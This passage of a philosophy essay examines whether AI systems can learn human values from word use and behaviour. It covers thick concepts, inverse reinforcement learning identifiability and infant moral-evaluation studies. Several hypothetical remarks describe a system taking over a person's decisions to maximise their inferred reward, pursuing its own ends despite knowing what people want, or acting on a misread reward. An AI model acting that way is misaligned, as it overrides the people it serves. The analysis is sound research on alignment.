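McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative judgments mainly express attitudes such as disapproval, not beliefs. A non-cognitivist might treat "cruel" as a neutral description with disapproval added. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, applied here to cruelty, McDowell's argument runs:

1. If "cruel" can be separated into a neutral description that fits exactly the cruel acts and a negative attitude, then someone could learn which acts the word applies to, including new ones, without understanding the attitude.
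2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the attitude.
3. So "cruel" cannot be separated in this way.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Suppose an outsider notes that the villagers call it cruel to beat a tethered dog, to read a child's diary aloud to her classmates, and to let a rival keep hoping for a job that someone else already has. They don't call a dentist cruel. "Causes pain" wrongly includes the dentist and leaves out the rival, who is still cheerful. "Harms someone for no benefit to them" excludes the dentist but wrongly includes a judge who fines a thief. The outsider can keep amending the description, while a villager who sees the point of the word applies it to new cases without needing a description.

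McDowell accepts that two acts alike in every other respect can't differ in cruelty. He concludes only that, however many cruel acts one lists in neutral terms, there "may be no way" of grouping just those acts together using only such terms. Philosophers call the stronger claim, that no such grouping exists, "shapelessness". Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for it in the literature and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

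The argument also supports only a weak form of the access claim, in which a learner must understand what the villagers care about but need not care about it too. McDowell's outsider fails because he cannot enter into the villagers' outlook even in imagination. An atheist, by contrast, can learn to use "blasphemous" as believers do by imagining their point of view.

This is a problem for a system that tries to separate evaluation from description. Suppose its developers have it learn a neutral category for "cruel" and then attach a negative value taken from the villagers' ratings. The category might fit every recorded case and still go wrong on new ones. Unlike the plus and quus problem, where too many rules fitted the record, the difficulty here is that possibly none of the descriptions available to the system fits future cases. A system that used its neutral description to reduce cruelty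 might do nothing about any cruelty that the description missed.

### Separating the attitude from the facts

Simon Blackburn defends the separation. A villager and a visitor can agree about everything that happened at the well, although only the villager disapproves. Reaching a verdict from the facts requires moral standards, and Blackburn denies that understanding concepts can show which standards are correct. In a passage Väyrynen quotes, he says that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused".

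Blackburn can also accept much of McDowell's second premise. He says that "evaluation drives extension", meaning that people's attitudes help determine which things a word applies to. Jokes show how this could be compatible with separation. The jokes that make a group of friends laugh may have nothing else in common, but the laughter is still a reaction to the jokes and distinct from hearing them.

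Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show how a definition could work along these lines. On their analysis, someone who calls a distribution "just" is saying that it is good and that it has certain properties that make any distribution with them good. The definition does not specify those properties. "Inhospitable" might similarly mean "bad because of certain features of how someone treats a visitor". An outsider could learn from this definition that the word concerns visitors, but to find out whether it covers the merchant, he would still have to know which ways of treating visitors the villagers think are bad.

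So on this reply, McDowell's first premise is false, because the meaning of "cruel" can have two parts even if the descriptive part does not pick out the cruel acts by itself. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, likewise objects that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept. But if the reply is right, the value learner cannot work as planned, by finding the cruel acts first and adding the attitude later, because it has to learn the attitude in order to find the acts.

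### Whether a learnable word must have a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject the possibility that McDowell leaves open. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, starts from how moral judgments change with new descriptive information. Someone who learns that an action broke a promise may judge it wrong, then right on hearing that it saved a life, then wrong again on hearing that many more people died as a result.

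Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, which Tsu (2012) sets out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is about learning. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it correctly to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that cruel acts have something in common, which learners come to recognise. They add that a moral word applies because of non-moral facts. If cruel acts had nothing non-moral in common, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

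The common feature need not be simple. Wittgenstein held that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games share one feature, others a second and others a third, then all games have at least one of the three. Such a list could be trivial, as "stealing or killing" would be for wrong acts, so their argument needs a pattern that carries over to new cases. They allow that this pattern may be enormously complex and that perhaps nobody can state it.

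Tsu collects several objections. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn only a short, clear pattern, and that nobody has produced one even for "game". This objection is weak, because people recognise faces and accents by features they cannot list. Another is based on Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. She concluded that people learn the features of typical examples, not a feature that all examples share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that being close enough to a typical example is itself a pattern.

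McDowell's view suggests a better objection, that the cases may belong together because of the people who respond to them. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. In China, he says, people would recognise this as filial piety. A visitor could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why they are acts of piety, let alone which other acts would be.

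However, a learner could study people's responses as well as the acts themselves. If cruel acts share only a tendency to make people with a certain upbringing recoil, the learner could in principle track that tendency by consulting such people or modelling them accurately. This gives Jackson, Pettit and Smith a pattern, and it is consistent with McDowell's point that nobody could find the pattern by examining the acts alone. The learner would still have to identify the right kind of recoil, which was the difficulty with Amina.

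Väyrynen doubts that the dispute has much to do with evaluation in particular. The things that fall under "pain" or "belief" may also share no pattern that one could describe without psychological terms. If he is right, "cruel" may be no harder for a machine to learn than "painful". That would be good news for value learning, though it wouldn't provide a neutral description of what Amina values.

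### Amina learns the word "inhospitable"

So far I have assumed that the recoil stays fixed while the learner looks for its pattern. Charles Taylor's essay "Self-Interpreting Animals" also casts doubt on this assumption. Taylor thinks that many emotions include a sense of how the situation matters to the person. To be ashamed, for instance, is partly to see something about oneself as degrading. How people see their situation depends partly on the descriptions they have for it, so finding new words for a feeling can change it. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* summarises the claim that expressing emotions may change how people understand themselves and how they feel. Taylor later developed this into a general theory that language makes new purposes and meanings possible. *The Language Animal*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his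 book of the same name, contrasts this theory with those that explain language by purposes people could have without language.

Suppose Amina sees the refusal at the well as a small child, before she knows the word "inhospitable". She recoils and looks for a cup to give the traveller water. When the householder later turns away the merchant, who has plenty of water, she feels nothing. Then an aunt teaches her the word. The next time she sees someone refuse a traveller water, she is indignant that he has failed a guest, and she wants to bring the traveller home instead of just handing him a cup. She now also recoils at how the householder treated the merchant.

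Her new reaction to the merchant suggests that the word did more than label a concern she already had. Her original distress may have turned into a concern for guests, or she may have acquired that concern while the distress stayed as it was. A case with thirst but no guest could help decide between these possibilities. If a jailer denies a prisoner water and Amina minds exactly as much as she did before the lesson, the old response has probably survived beside a new one. If she now minds less because a prisoner isn't a guest, the lesson has altered the old response.

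Even that result would not establish Taylor's claim. Amina's aunt presumably also scolded her for ignoring visitors and showed her how to receive them, so the practice may have changed her feelings without the word. If the word did cause the change, that would support only the acquisition claim. Taylor makes the constitution claim that describing a feeling as indignation at inhospitality partly makes it the feeling it is.

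Accepting a description cannot always make it true, since Taylor also thinks that people can put a feeling into words well or badly. If the aunt had said that Amina only wanted the water for herself, Amina could have rejected this as false. So her recoil must have had some character before she had words for it, enough to rule out greed but perhaps not enough to decide between cruelty and inhospitality. A learner looking for this earlier response should record how people react to cases before it offers them any words for their reactions.

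### Language models as outsiders

Language models look like a counterexample to McDowell. They have never been thirsty or received a guest, yet they use evaluative words fluently about situations that are new to them. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model does this with real dilemmas. The researchers took 5,728 posts from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options and their benefits and drawbacks. They had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town, it gave fulfilment and stability.

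Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and both accepted 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.833. But they saw GPT-4o's justification for each label and judged whether the label was appropriate. In the well example, an annotator might reasonably accept "compassion", "hospitality" and "fairness" alike. The study also assumes that a single dominant value motivates each option. The acceptance rate shows that the model uses value words in ways competent speakers find acceptable, which is easier than picking the word those speakers would have picked themselves.

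A second check was more independent. GPT-4o had produced 2,288 different values, which an automatic procedure grouped into four broad ones. Two researchers separately sorted 458 of the values into the same four groups and agreed on 423. Their choice matched the automatic grouping for 96.7% of those 423. This check tests whether the words belong together, but not whether they fit the situations.

Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose between the options. All three consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. So GPT-4o can recognise that an option is the caring one and still choose the other, as we would expect from Blackburn's separation of description from attitude. But people do this too, and McDowell requires only that the learner understand the evaluative outlook.

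Small changes to a familiar case are a harder test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models matched human moral ratings on 30 scenarios, but often failed to match them when changing a few words altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, whereas the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The paper attributes this to models generalising from similar wording instead of similar meaning. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) found that many models made a related error, classing a passage as moralising merely because it contained words such as "duty" or "wrong", even in a quotation. One would expect McDowell's outsider to make these mistakes, but newer models may not make them, and mistakes that better training removes are poor evidence for a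 limit in principle.

Agreement about verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral cases. The models often agreed with the human majority, but they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping even when the verdicts matched. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the points raised only by people with those raised only by models. Consequences, harm and benefit made up a larger share of the human-only points, while practical wisdom or framing made up a larger share of the model-only points. Those shares come from the 100 of the 500 cases in which the human-only points were most concentrated, and they don't show how often either side mentioned harm overall.

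*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) makes the largest of these comparisons. It uses 251,334 crowd-sourced judgments about everyday actions to score how typical each action is of ten categories, including care, cheating and betrayal, and finds that models preserve this human classification only weakly. The study kept only entries with a single annotator, so some of the mismatch may reflect individual annotators' quirks. The weak result is still a useful check on the 92%, because the human judgments came first and were not responses to a model's suggestions.

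None of this tests McDowell's second premise directly, because language models aren't outsiders in his sense. They have learned from text in which people praise and blame one another and argue about what is cruel. A fairer test would train a model on text without evaluative language, show it neutral descriptions of acts labelled by whether the villagers call them cruel, and see whether it could classify new ones. If it could, that would be evidence against the premise.

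Existing models give Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support. A trained network is finite, so when it applies "cruel" correctly to new cases it must be using some pattern, even if nobody can state it. But its training text was full of evaluative language, and the pattern may be evaluative too.

### Predicting a word and getting it right

Suppose a model learns to predict exactly whom Amina's neighbours will call inhospitable. They have always turned lepers away, and nobody has ever called this inhospitable. Then a traveller persuades them that lepers are guests like any others, and they say they have been inhospitable for generations. The model could predict both the old and the new usage perfectly. But the neighbours now believe the old usage was mistaken, and we can't tell whether they are right from a record of who says what and when.

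Elstein and Hurka's analysis explains the difference between predicting which distributions people will call just and knowing which ones are just. The prediction requires knowing which features people *think* make a distribution good, while the knowledge requires knowing which features actually do, and even fully competent speakers can be wrong about that. For the same reason, agreement between a model and its users on the word "fairness" may mean little. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that the model and its users may apply the word by different criteria. They want models to give reasons when changing position, partly to reveal such mismatches.

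People can also understand a thick word but reject the values behind it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual display may know what others will call lewd but refuse to use the word herself. A system that treated successful prediction of how people use "lewd" as evidence of what everyone values would attribute to her a morality she rejects.

The learner could also predict how the villagers would correct themselves after hearing new arguments, and might then have foreseen their change of mind about lepers. But a clever miser could perhaps have persuaded the same villagers that travellers have no claim on anyone's water. The learner needs a standard for treating the first change as a correction and the second as a corruption, and it cannot get that standard by predicting either one.

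## What behaviour alone reveals about values

The villagers' actions may be better evidence of their values than how they use words. If people generally act to get what they want, a learner could infer their values from their actions.

The main method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the learner observes behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Researchers describe the behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They also use a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, to represent patience. A reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much, so a lower γ means a more impatient person.

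### When the learner knows how a person plans

Suppose the learner knows that Amina always chooses the plan with the highest total reward. Her behaviour still fits many reward functions. One that gives zero to everything fits whatever she does, because every plan is then equally good. A less trivial method, potential shaping, turns any reward function R₁ into another, R₂:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

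Here s is the situation she acts in, a is her action, and s′ is the situation that results. Φ can assign any number to each situation, except that it must assign zero to final ones. The added terms cancel over the course of a plan, leaving only −Φ for the plan's starting situation. Every plan's total therefore changes by the same amount, so her best plan stays the best.

For example, Amina can walk to the well, fill a cup and hand it to the traveller. She values the walk at −6 and his drinking at 10. γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while she holds a full cup and 0 otherwise.

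| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches a cup of water | −6 | 3 |
| Hands it to the traveller | 10 | 0 |
| Stands holding the full cup | 0 | −1 |
| Pours the water away | 0 | −10 |

Helping is worth −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 under R₁ and 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 under R₂. Doing nothing is worth 0 under both, so she helps either way. But under R₁ she puts up with a walk so that a thirsty man can drink, while under R₂ she likes fetching water, gains nothing from his drinking, and hands over the cup because she dislikes holding it.

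Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that such ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the behaviour leads to the same result. A system can use either R₁ or R₂ to find Amina's best plan, but not to determine what she cares about.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how more varied evidence can help identify a reward function. If Amina becomes more impatient and γ falls to 0.5, helping is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 under R₁, so she stays where she is. Under R₂ it is still worth 3, so she helps. Observing her at both levels of patience would tell the two reward functions apart.

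Their general result concerns people who choose better actions more often but choose every action sometimes. With n situations and k actions, the learner has to find nk rewards. The probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n undetermined. Observing the policy under a second discount rate, or in an environment where actions have sufficiently different consequences, can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

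This method assumes that the reward function is the same in both cases. If Amina is impatient because she is hungry, her concern for travellers may have weakened too. The learner could instead compare two people who differ in patience, a case that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses, but this would require knowing beforehand that they value the same things.

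Varying the environment also helps less if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, which Skalse and colleagues allow but Cao and colleagues do not. Potential shaping then leaves the best plans unchanged in every environment with the same discount rate. Different rewards for an action's outcomes can also have the same average. Suppose Amina gives water to travellers so weak that half of them drop the cup. A reward of 10 when the traveller drinks and 0 when he drops the cup averages 5, but so does a reward of 0 when he drinks and 10 when he drops it. Both fit her behaviour. A system that learned the second reward and then met travellers with steady hands would have a reason to knock the cups away. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with this kind of data, the average reward the system learns for an action can take any value once the action's consequences differ from those in training.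 Watching Amina with steady travellers as well as weak ones would help to rule out the second reward.

A learner could also ask people to compare two courses of events. Skalse and colleagues find that, in theory, these comparisons can reveal more when people sometimes make mistakes. If people err more often when the two are close in value, their error rate shows how much better one is, whereas perfect answers show only which is better. But learning from errors in this way requires unlimited data and a correct formula for how people make mistakes.

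Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the potential-shaping result for much more general kinds of situation and action, and adds that rewards for things that never happen are also undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) select one reward by normalisation, a convention such as setting the reward for one action to zero. This makes the answer unique but gives no reason to think it true. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers people who respond to each other's choices, and aims to find a reward that roughly preserves their strategic behaviour rather than their exact reward. More encouragingly, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement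 Learning* (2026) describes a proof that data from sufficiently varied environments let a learner apply its results to new ones, even if it hasn't fully identified the reward.

### When the learner does not know how a person plans

All these results depend on knowing how Amina gets from what she values to what she does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that earlier work on this problem consistently assumes people discount future rewards at a constant rate. Even this assumption is doubtful, because many people mind waiting from today until tomorrow but hardly care whether something happens in 100 days or 101. People also forget things and misjudge risks. So the learner has to infer both Amina's way of planning and her reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to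 infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that her behaviour cannot determine both.

They use "planner" for whatever connects a person's reward function to their policy, including all their biases. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so p(R) = π. They then suppose that the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation. This is far more evidence than any real observer could collect, and it includes the sort of facts that a dispositional account of values appeals to.

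Their theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Because this planner produces π whatever R is, knowing π alone doesn't rule out any R.

At the well, Amina can fetch water or walk away, and she fetches water. Here are three explanations of her choice:

| Planner | Reward for fetching water | Reward for walking away | What Amina would value |
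|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | The traveller's drinking |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | The traveller's going thirsty |
| Indifferent: fetches water whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

All three pairs can cover everything Amina would ever do. A system that accepted the rational pair would bring travellers water, one that accepted the anti-rational pair would keep it from them, and one that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for her. Even the rational pair stops being sensible when it covers her whole life, because it treats every action as exactly what she wanted. If she once gave a traveller salt water by mistake, the pair would imply that she wanted him to drink it.

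This is a much worse problem than potential shaping. R₁ and R₂ implied different reasons for Amina's help, but the same plan was best under both, and further observation could separate them. The three pairs in the table lead to opposite policies for an AI system, and observing Amina in new environments cannot separate them because they all fit her behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also measure how badly a system could do by its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best possible total. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

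### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

It is natural to reply that a woman who wants travellers to suffer and always gets it wrong is a needlessly elaborate hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Amina can produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than her policy.
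2. A short program can build each of the three degenerate pairs from her policy. For the indifferent pair, it need only say "produce this policy" and set every reward to zero. So these pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, takes very little extra code. So every fitting pair has an opposite of about the same complexity.
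4. A sensible pair, one that agrees with human judgments about when people are being irrational, contains a lot of information that is not in the policy. So it is more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first three steps require a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program, but they would first have to work out which pair that is.

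The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by evidence about human biases. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each kind of goods. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs when they hear an argument. Choosing a pair therefore adds information about whoever chooses it.

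The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. In that case the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would still not single it out. Step 3 alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a concern for travellers from a wish to see them suffer, because an instruction to take the highest-scoring action is no shorter than an instruction to take the lowest.

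Looking inside the person's brain may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and guess from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. Both explanations fit her decision, but they involve different calculations. Someone who could read her calculation could tell which explanation was right if they knew which part of it represented the cards and which part represented Bob. Those parts aren't labelled in the brain, so the learner again has to interpret what it finds.

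### The assumptions people make about each other

People regularly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and think any value learner needs some assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption might be that people seldom want the opposite of what they work for, or that someone who regrets an action has usually made a mistake.

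Some researchers begin with tasks where they think they already know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses such tasks to estimate how people plan, including a study that measured driving skill on the assumption that drivers want to avoid obstacles. A learner could then apply that estimate to cases where it doesn't know the reward. This is a reasonable approach, but the claim that drivers want to avoid obstacles is itself a normative assumption. The way people plan may also change from one setting to another. Amina might plan carefully in a driving game and badly when a householder has made her angry.

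When the miser persuades the villagers that travellers have no claim on their water, these assumptions determine how we explain the change. Either the villagers reason well throughout and now value different things, or they value what they always did and the miser has interfered with their planning. Both explanations predict everything the villagers do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same problem arises when an AI system changes someone's behaviour. They add that a system trying to maximise the reward of an imperfectly rational person would gain by taking over that person's decisions. Knowing someone's reward function is therefore not enough to protect them, because they may also value deciding for themselves.

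### Charity and triangulation

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson discussed a similar problem. An interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances, but whether they accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. If a villager accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that it is dry, if she is always wrong about the weather.

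Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter works out what the speaker means by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson later argued that the interpreter must also find a good deal of agreement with the speaker about what is worth wanting. Charity therefore serves the same purpose as a normative assumption, because it holds one unknown roughly steady so that the interpreter can find the other.

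For Armstrong and Mindermann, there is a true planner and a true reward function, but the learner lacks the information to find them. Davidson thought that charity was a condition of having beliefs and desires at all. On his view, the anti-rational Amina is impossible, rather than a possibility we can't rule out. If someone reliably brings water to thirsty people, protects their wells and is pleased when they drink, it makes no sense to say that she really wants them to go thirsty.

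This is a convincing reply to the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, but it helps much less in choosing between the explanations a real learner would face. Amina's indifference to a distant famine, for example, could still be either a lapse or an accurate expression of her values, and both explanations make her largely rational. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit a speaker equally well, and compared them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That comparison suits the constant that Cao and colleagues leave open, which affects nothing, but not the famine, because an AI system would send food on Amina's behalf under one interpretation and not under the other.

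An interpreter applying the principle of charity will also favour whichever explanation brings Amina's values closer to their own. Someone who thinks distant strangers matter will tend to see her inaction as a lapse. If a value learner relied on its designers' standards in this way, we could not conclude that it had found a baseline independent of those standards.

In later papers, Davidson argued that communication is necessary for having thoughts in the first place. His triangulation argument, applied to Amina, goes roughly as follows:

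1. Her response at the well has many causes, including the refusal, the light that reaches her eyes and the activity in her visual system.
2. Her response is a thought about the refusal only if something singles out the refusal from these other causes.
3. Nothing about Amina alone can do this.
4. A second onlooker can. If both respond to the refusal and to each other's responses, the refusal is the cause they share, since each has her own eyes and brain.
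5. To have a thought, Amina must also understand that it could be false, and she can get this understanding only by communicating with someone whose responses sometimes differ from hers.
6. So she can have thoughts about the world only if she has communicated with someone else.

If this is right, it supports the constitution claim for any value that involves thinking about the world, because interaction with other people partly determines what Amina's attitude is about. But the solitary Amina who marks her snares is a counterexample to step 5, if she really corrects her own mistakes. Step 4 also establishes less than value learning needs. The two onlookers respond to the same refusal, but it is cruel, inhospitable and unfair, so the shared cause doesn't show which of these features they are responding to. They would have to compare their responses to many other cases, and even then a sceptic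 like Kripke's could ask what determines how they would respond to new ones.

An AI system with a camera at the well could perhaps be the second onlooker. On Davidson's account, it would then help determine what Amina's thoughts are about, rather than only observe her. This would probably make little difference to an adult who has spent decades talking to other people. But if a child learned to talk mainly with such a system, the system's responses could partly determine the values it was supposed to discover.

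### Whether a learner has to use language

By contrast, LaCroix's argument that robust value alignment requires language is about passing on information. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) develops the argument by treating alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent). One of the paper's examples is a car owner who relies on a mechanic to say which repairs the car needs.

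He uses a result from economics to show that the trouble comes from unequal information, not conflicting values. A principal who has all the agent's information can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done, even if the two want different things. An agent can also fail despite wanting the same thing as the principal. In his example, the principal picks a number, and both get paid only if the agent guesses it.

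The guessing game shows that ignorance can cause failure even when there is no conflict. But the contract works only if someone can enforce it and the agent cares about the penalty. A car owner who knows which repairs are unnecessary can refuse to pay for them. An AI system might know exactly what Amina wants and still pursue something else, undeterred by a contract. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic result comes from an idealised model. His own definition of the alignment problem also lists misaligned objectives as one way it can arise, which fits badly with his claim that alignment is primarily about information.

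He favours language over behaviour because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, waiting for enough examples could be too slow when the stakes are high, and people's values change. Asking people what they prefer is quicker than watching them. These are good reasons to accept the weaker claim he falls back on, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values, but they don't show that it is necessary.

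The theorem about planners also applies to language, because speech is a form of behaviour. If Amina says "I want him to drink", her words are part of her policy. The anti-rational planner produces them from a wish that the traveller go thirsty, and the indifferent planner produces them from no wish at all. To learn anything from what she says, the system has to assume that she is usually sincere and usually knows what she wants. With that assumption, a single sentence can convey more than months of observation. But a similar assumption about her actions would make them informative too, so the system seems to need the assumption rather than language.

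LaCroix's stronger claim is hard to falsify. In 2024 he regarded the output of language models as meaningless, so poor alignment in these models would not refute him. He also says that a future model that understood language and was better aligned would support his view. Only a robustly aligned system without language would be a counterexample, and nobody has built one.

If his argument succeeds, it supports the access claim only for people's more complex values. He also observes that people use language to pass norms and goals to later generations, which supports the acquisition claim. Neither point supports the constitution claim.

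### Inferring values that nobody has shown

De Font-Reaulx gives a reason to think a learner could manage with much less communication. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health and a scorpion would threaten it. Similarly, a learner that knew Amina wanted travellers to stay healthy could work out without being told that she would object to a tannery upstream of the well. For values that depend on other values, this counts against a strict access claim.

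However, de Font-Reaulx's argument is about extending known values, and he sets aside how to learn the initial ones. He accepts that behaviour is ambiguous. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. De Font-Reaulx would use prior information to decide, such as Ben's hatred of anchovies, but this is already information about Ben's values. Ben's beliefs are uncertain too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves an agent's beliefs about the world undetermined, as well as its goals.

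The rational structure of values also doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation. Suppose that flu has a value of −10 for Miriam and avoiding it a value of 0, and that a vaccination lowers her chance of flu by 30 percentage points. In De Font-Reaulx's formula, the vaccination is worth −10 × −0.3 = 3. If flu is worth +10 to her instead, the vaccination is worth −3, and an anti-rational Miriam gets vaccinated because it is the worst option. Reversing every intrinsic value reverses every value that depends on it, so both explanations fit everything she does. A learner that started from the reversed explanation would infer that she would welcome an epidemic.

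But the same structure means that a learner could infer a lot from a little independent evidence. If it established that Miriam really dislikes having the flu, and that she plans the same way throughout her life, it could reject the reversed explanation for all her other values as well.

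## Evaluative responses before language and across cultures

Infants might supply that independent evidence. If they favour some ways of treating others before anyone has taught them to, a value learner could take that response as given and use it to infer the values people form later. Wittgenstein's primitive reactions include a response of this sort to pain, and psychologists have looked for a similar response to helping.

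### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known experiment appears in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. On a later attempt, either a "helper" shape pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. After seeing both events several times, the infants could reach for the helper or the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. Infants showed no clear preference when the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself.

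The infants had nothing to gain from the climber's success. The researchers, quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, stress that the evaluations "do not stem from infants' own experiences with the actors involved". But they also suggest that the preference evolved to help people tell friend from foe, so an infant who reaches for the helper may just want a helpful companion. That preference would be closer to Amina's fear of the householder than to a concern about cruelty.

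Hamlin's *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) proposes that humans have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains what they learn later. Such a core would make an excellent baseline for value learning, but it would have to be present before upbringing and last through it, and experiments on infants test only whether it is present before.

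In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so a simpler explanation is that infants liked the bouncing and chose the shape they associated with it. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reported that when the climber bounced at the bottom instead, after the hinderer's push, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that infants favour the helper when the climber keeps looking towards the top of the hill, which shows them what it is trying to do. Her explanation is plausible, since a push up the hill only helps a climber that is trying to get up it. It also means that the preference can depend on a detail as small as the direction of a puppet's eyes.

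### The replication in 37 laboratories

Smaller attempts to repeat these findings had mixed results. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice repeated a related experiment in which puppets helped or hindered another puppet that was trying to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. The researchers found no reliable preference in either repetition.

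A consortium called ManyBabies organised a much larger test of the hill experiment. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, 567 of whom met the conditions for the analysis. Of those who saw one character help or hinder another, 49.3% chose the helper, compared with 26 of 28 infants in the original experiment. Of those who saw a character push an inanimate object up or down, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

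Experimenters try to make sure that infants take in the show by repeating the events until their attention drops, which is called habituation. Across both kinds of show, habituation made no reliable difference to which character these infants chose. The published analysis had seemed to show an effect, because 53.3% of habituated infants chose the helper or the character that pushed upwards, compared with 49.2% of the others. *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (Lucca, Yuen and Wang, 2025) explains that the reported effect held only for the shows with an inanimate object.

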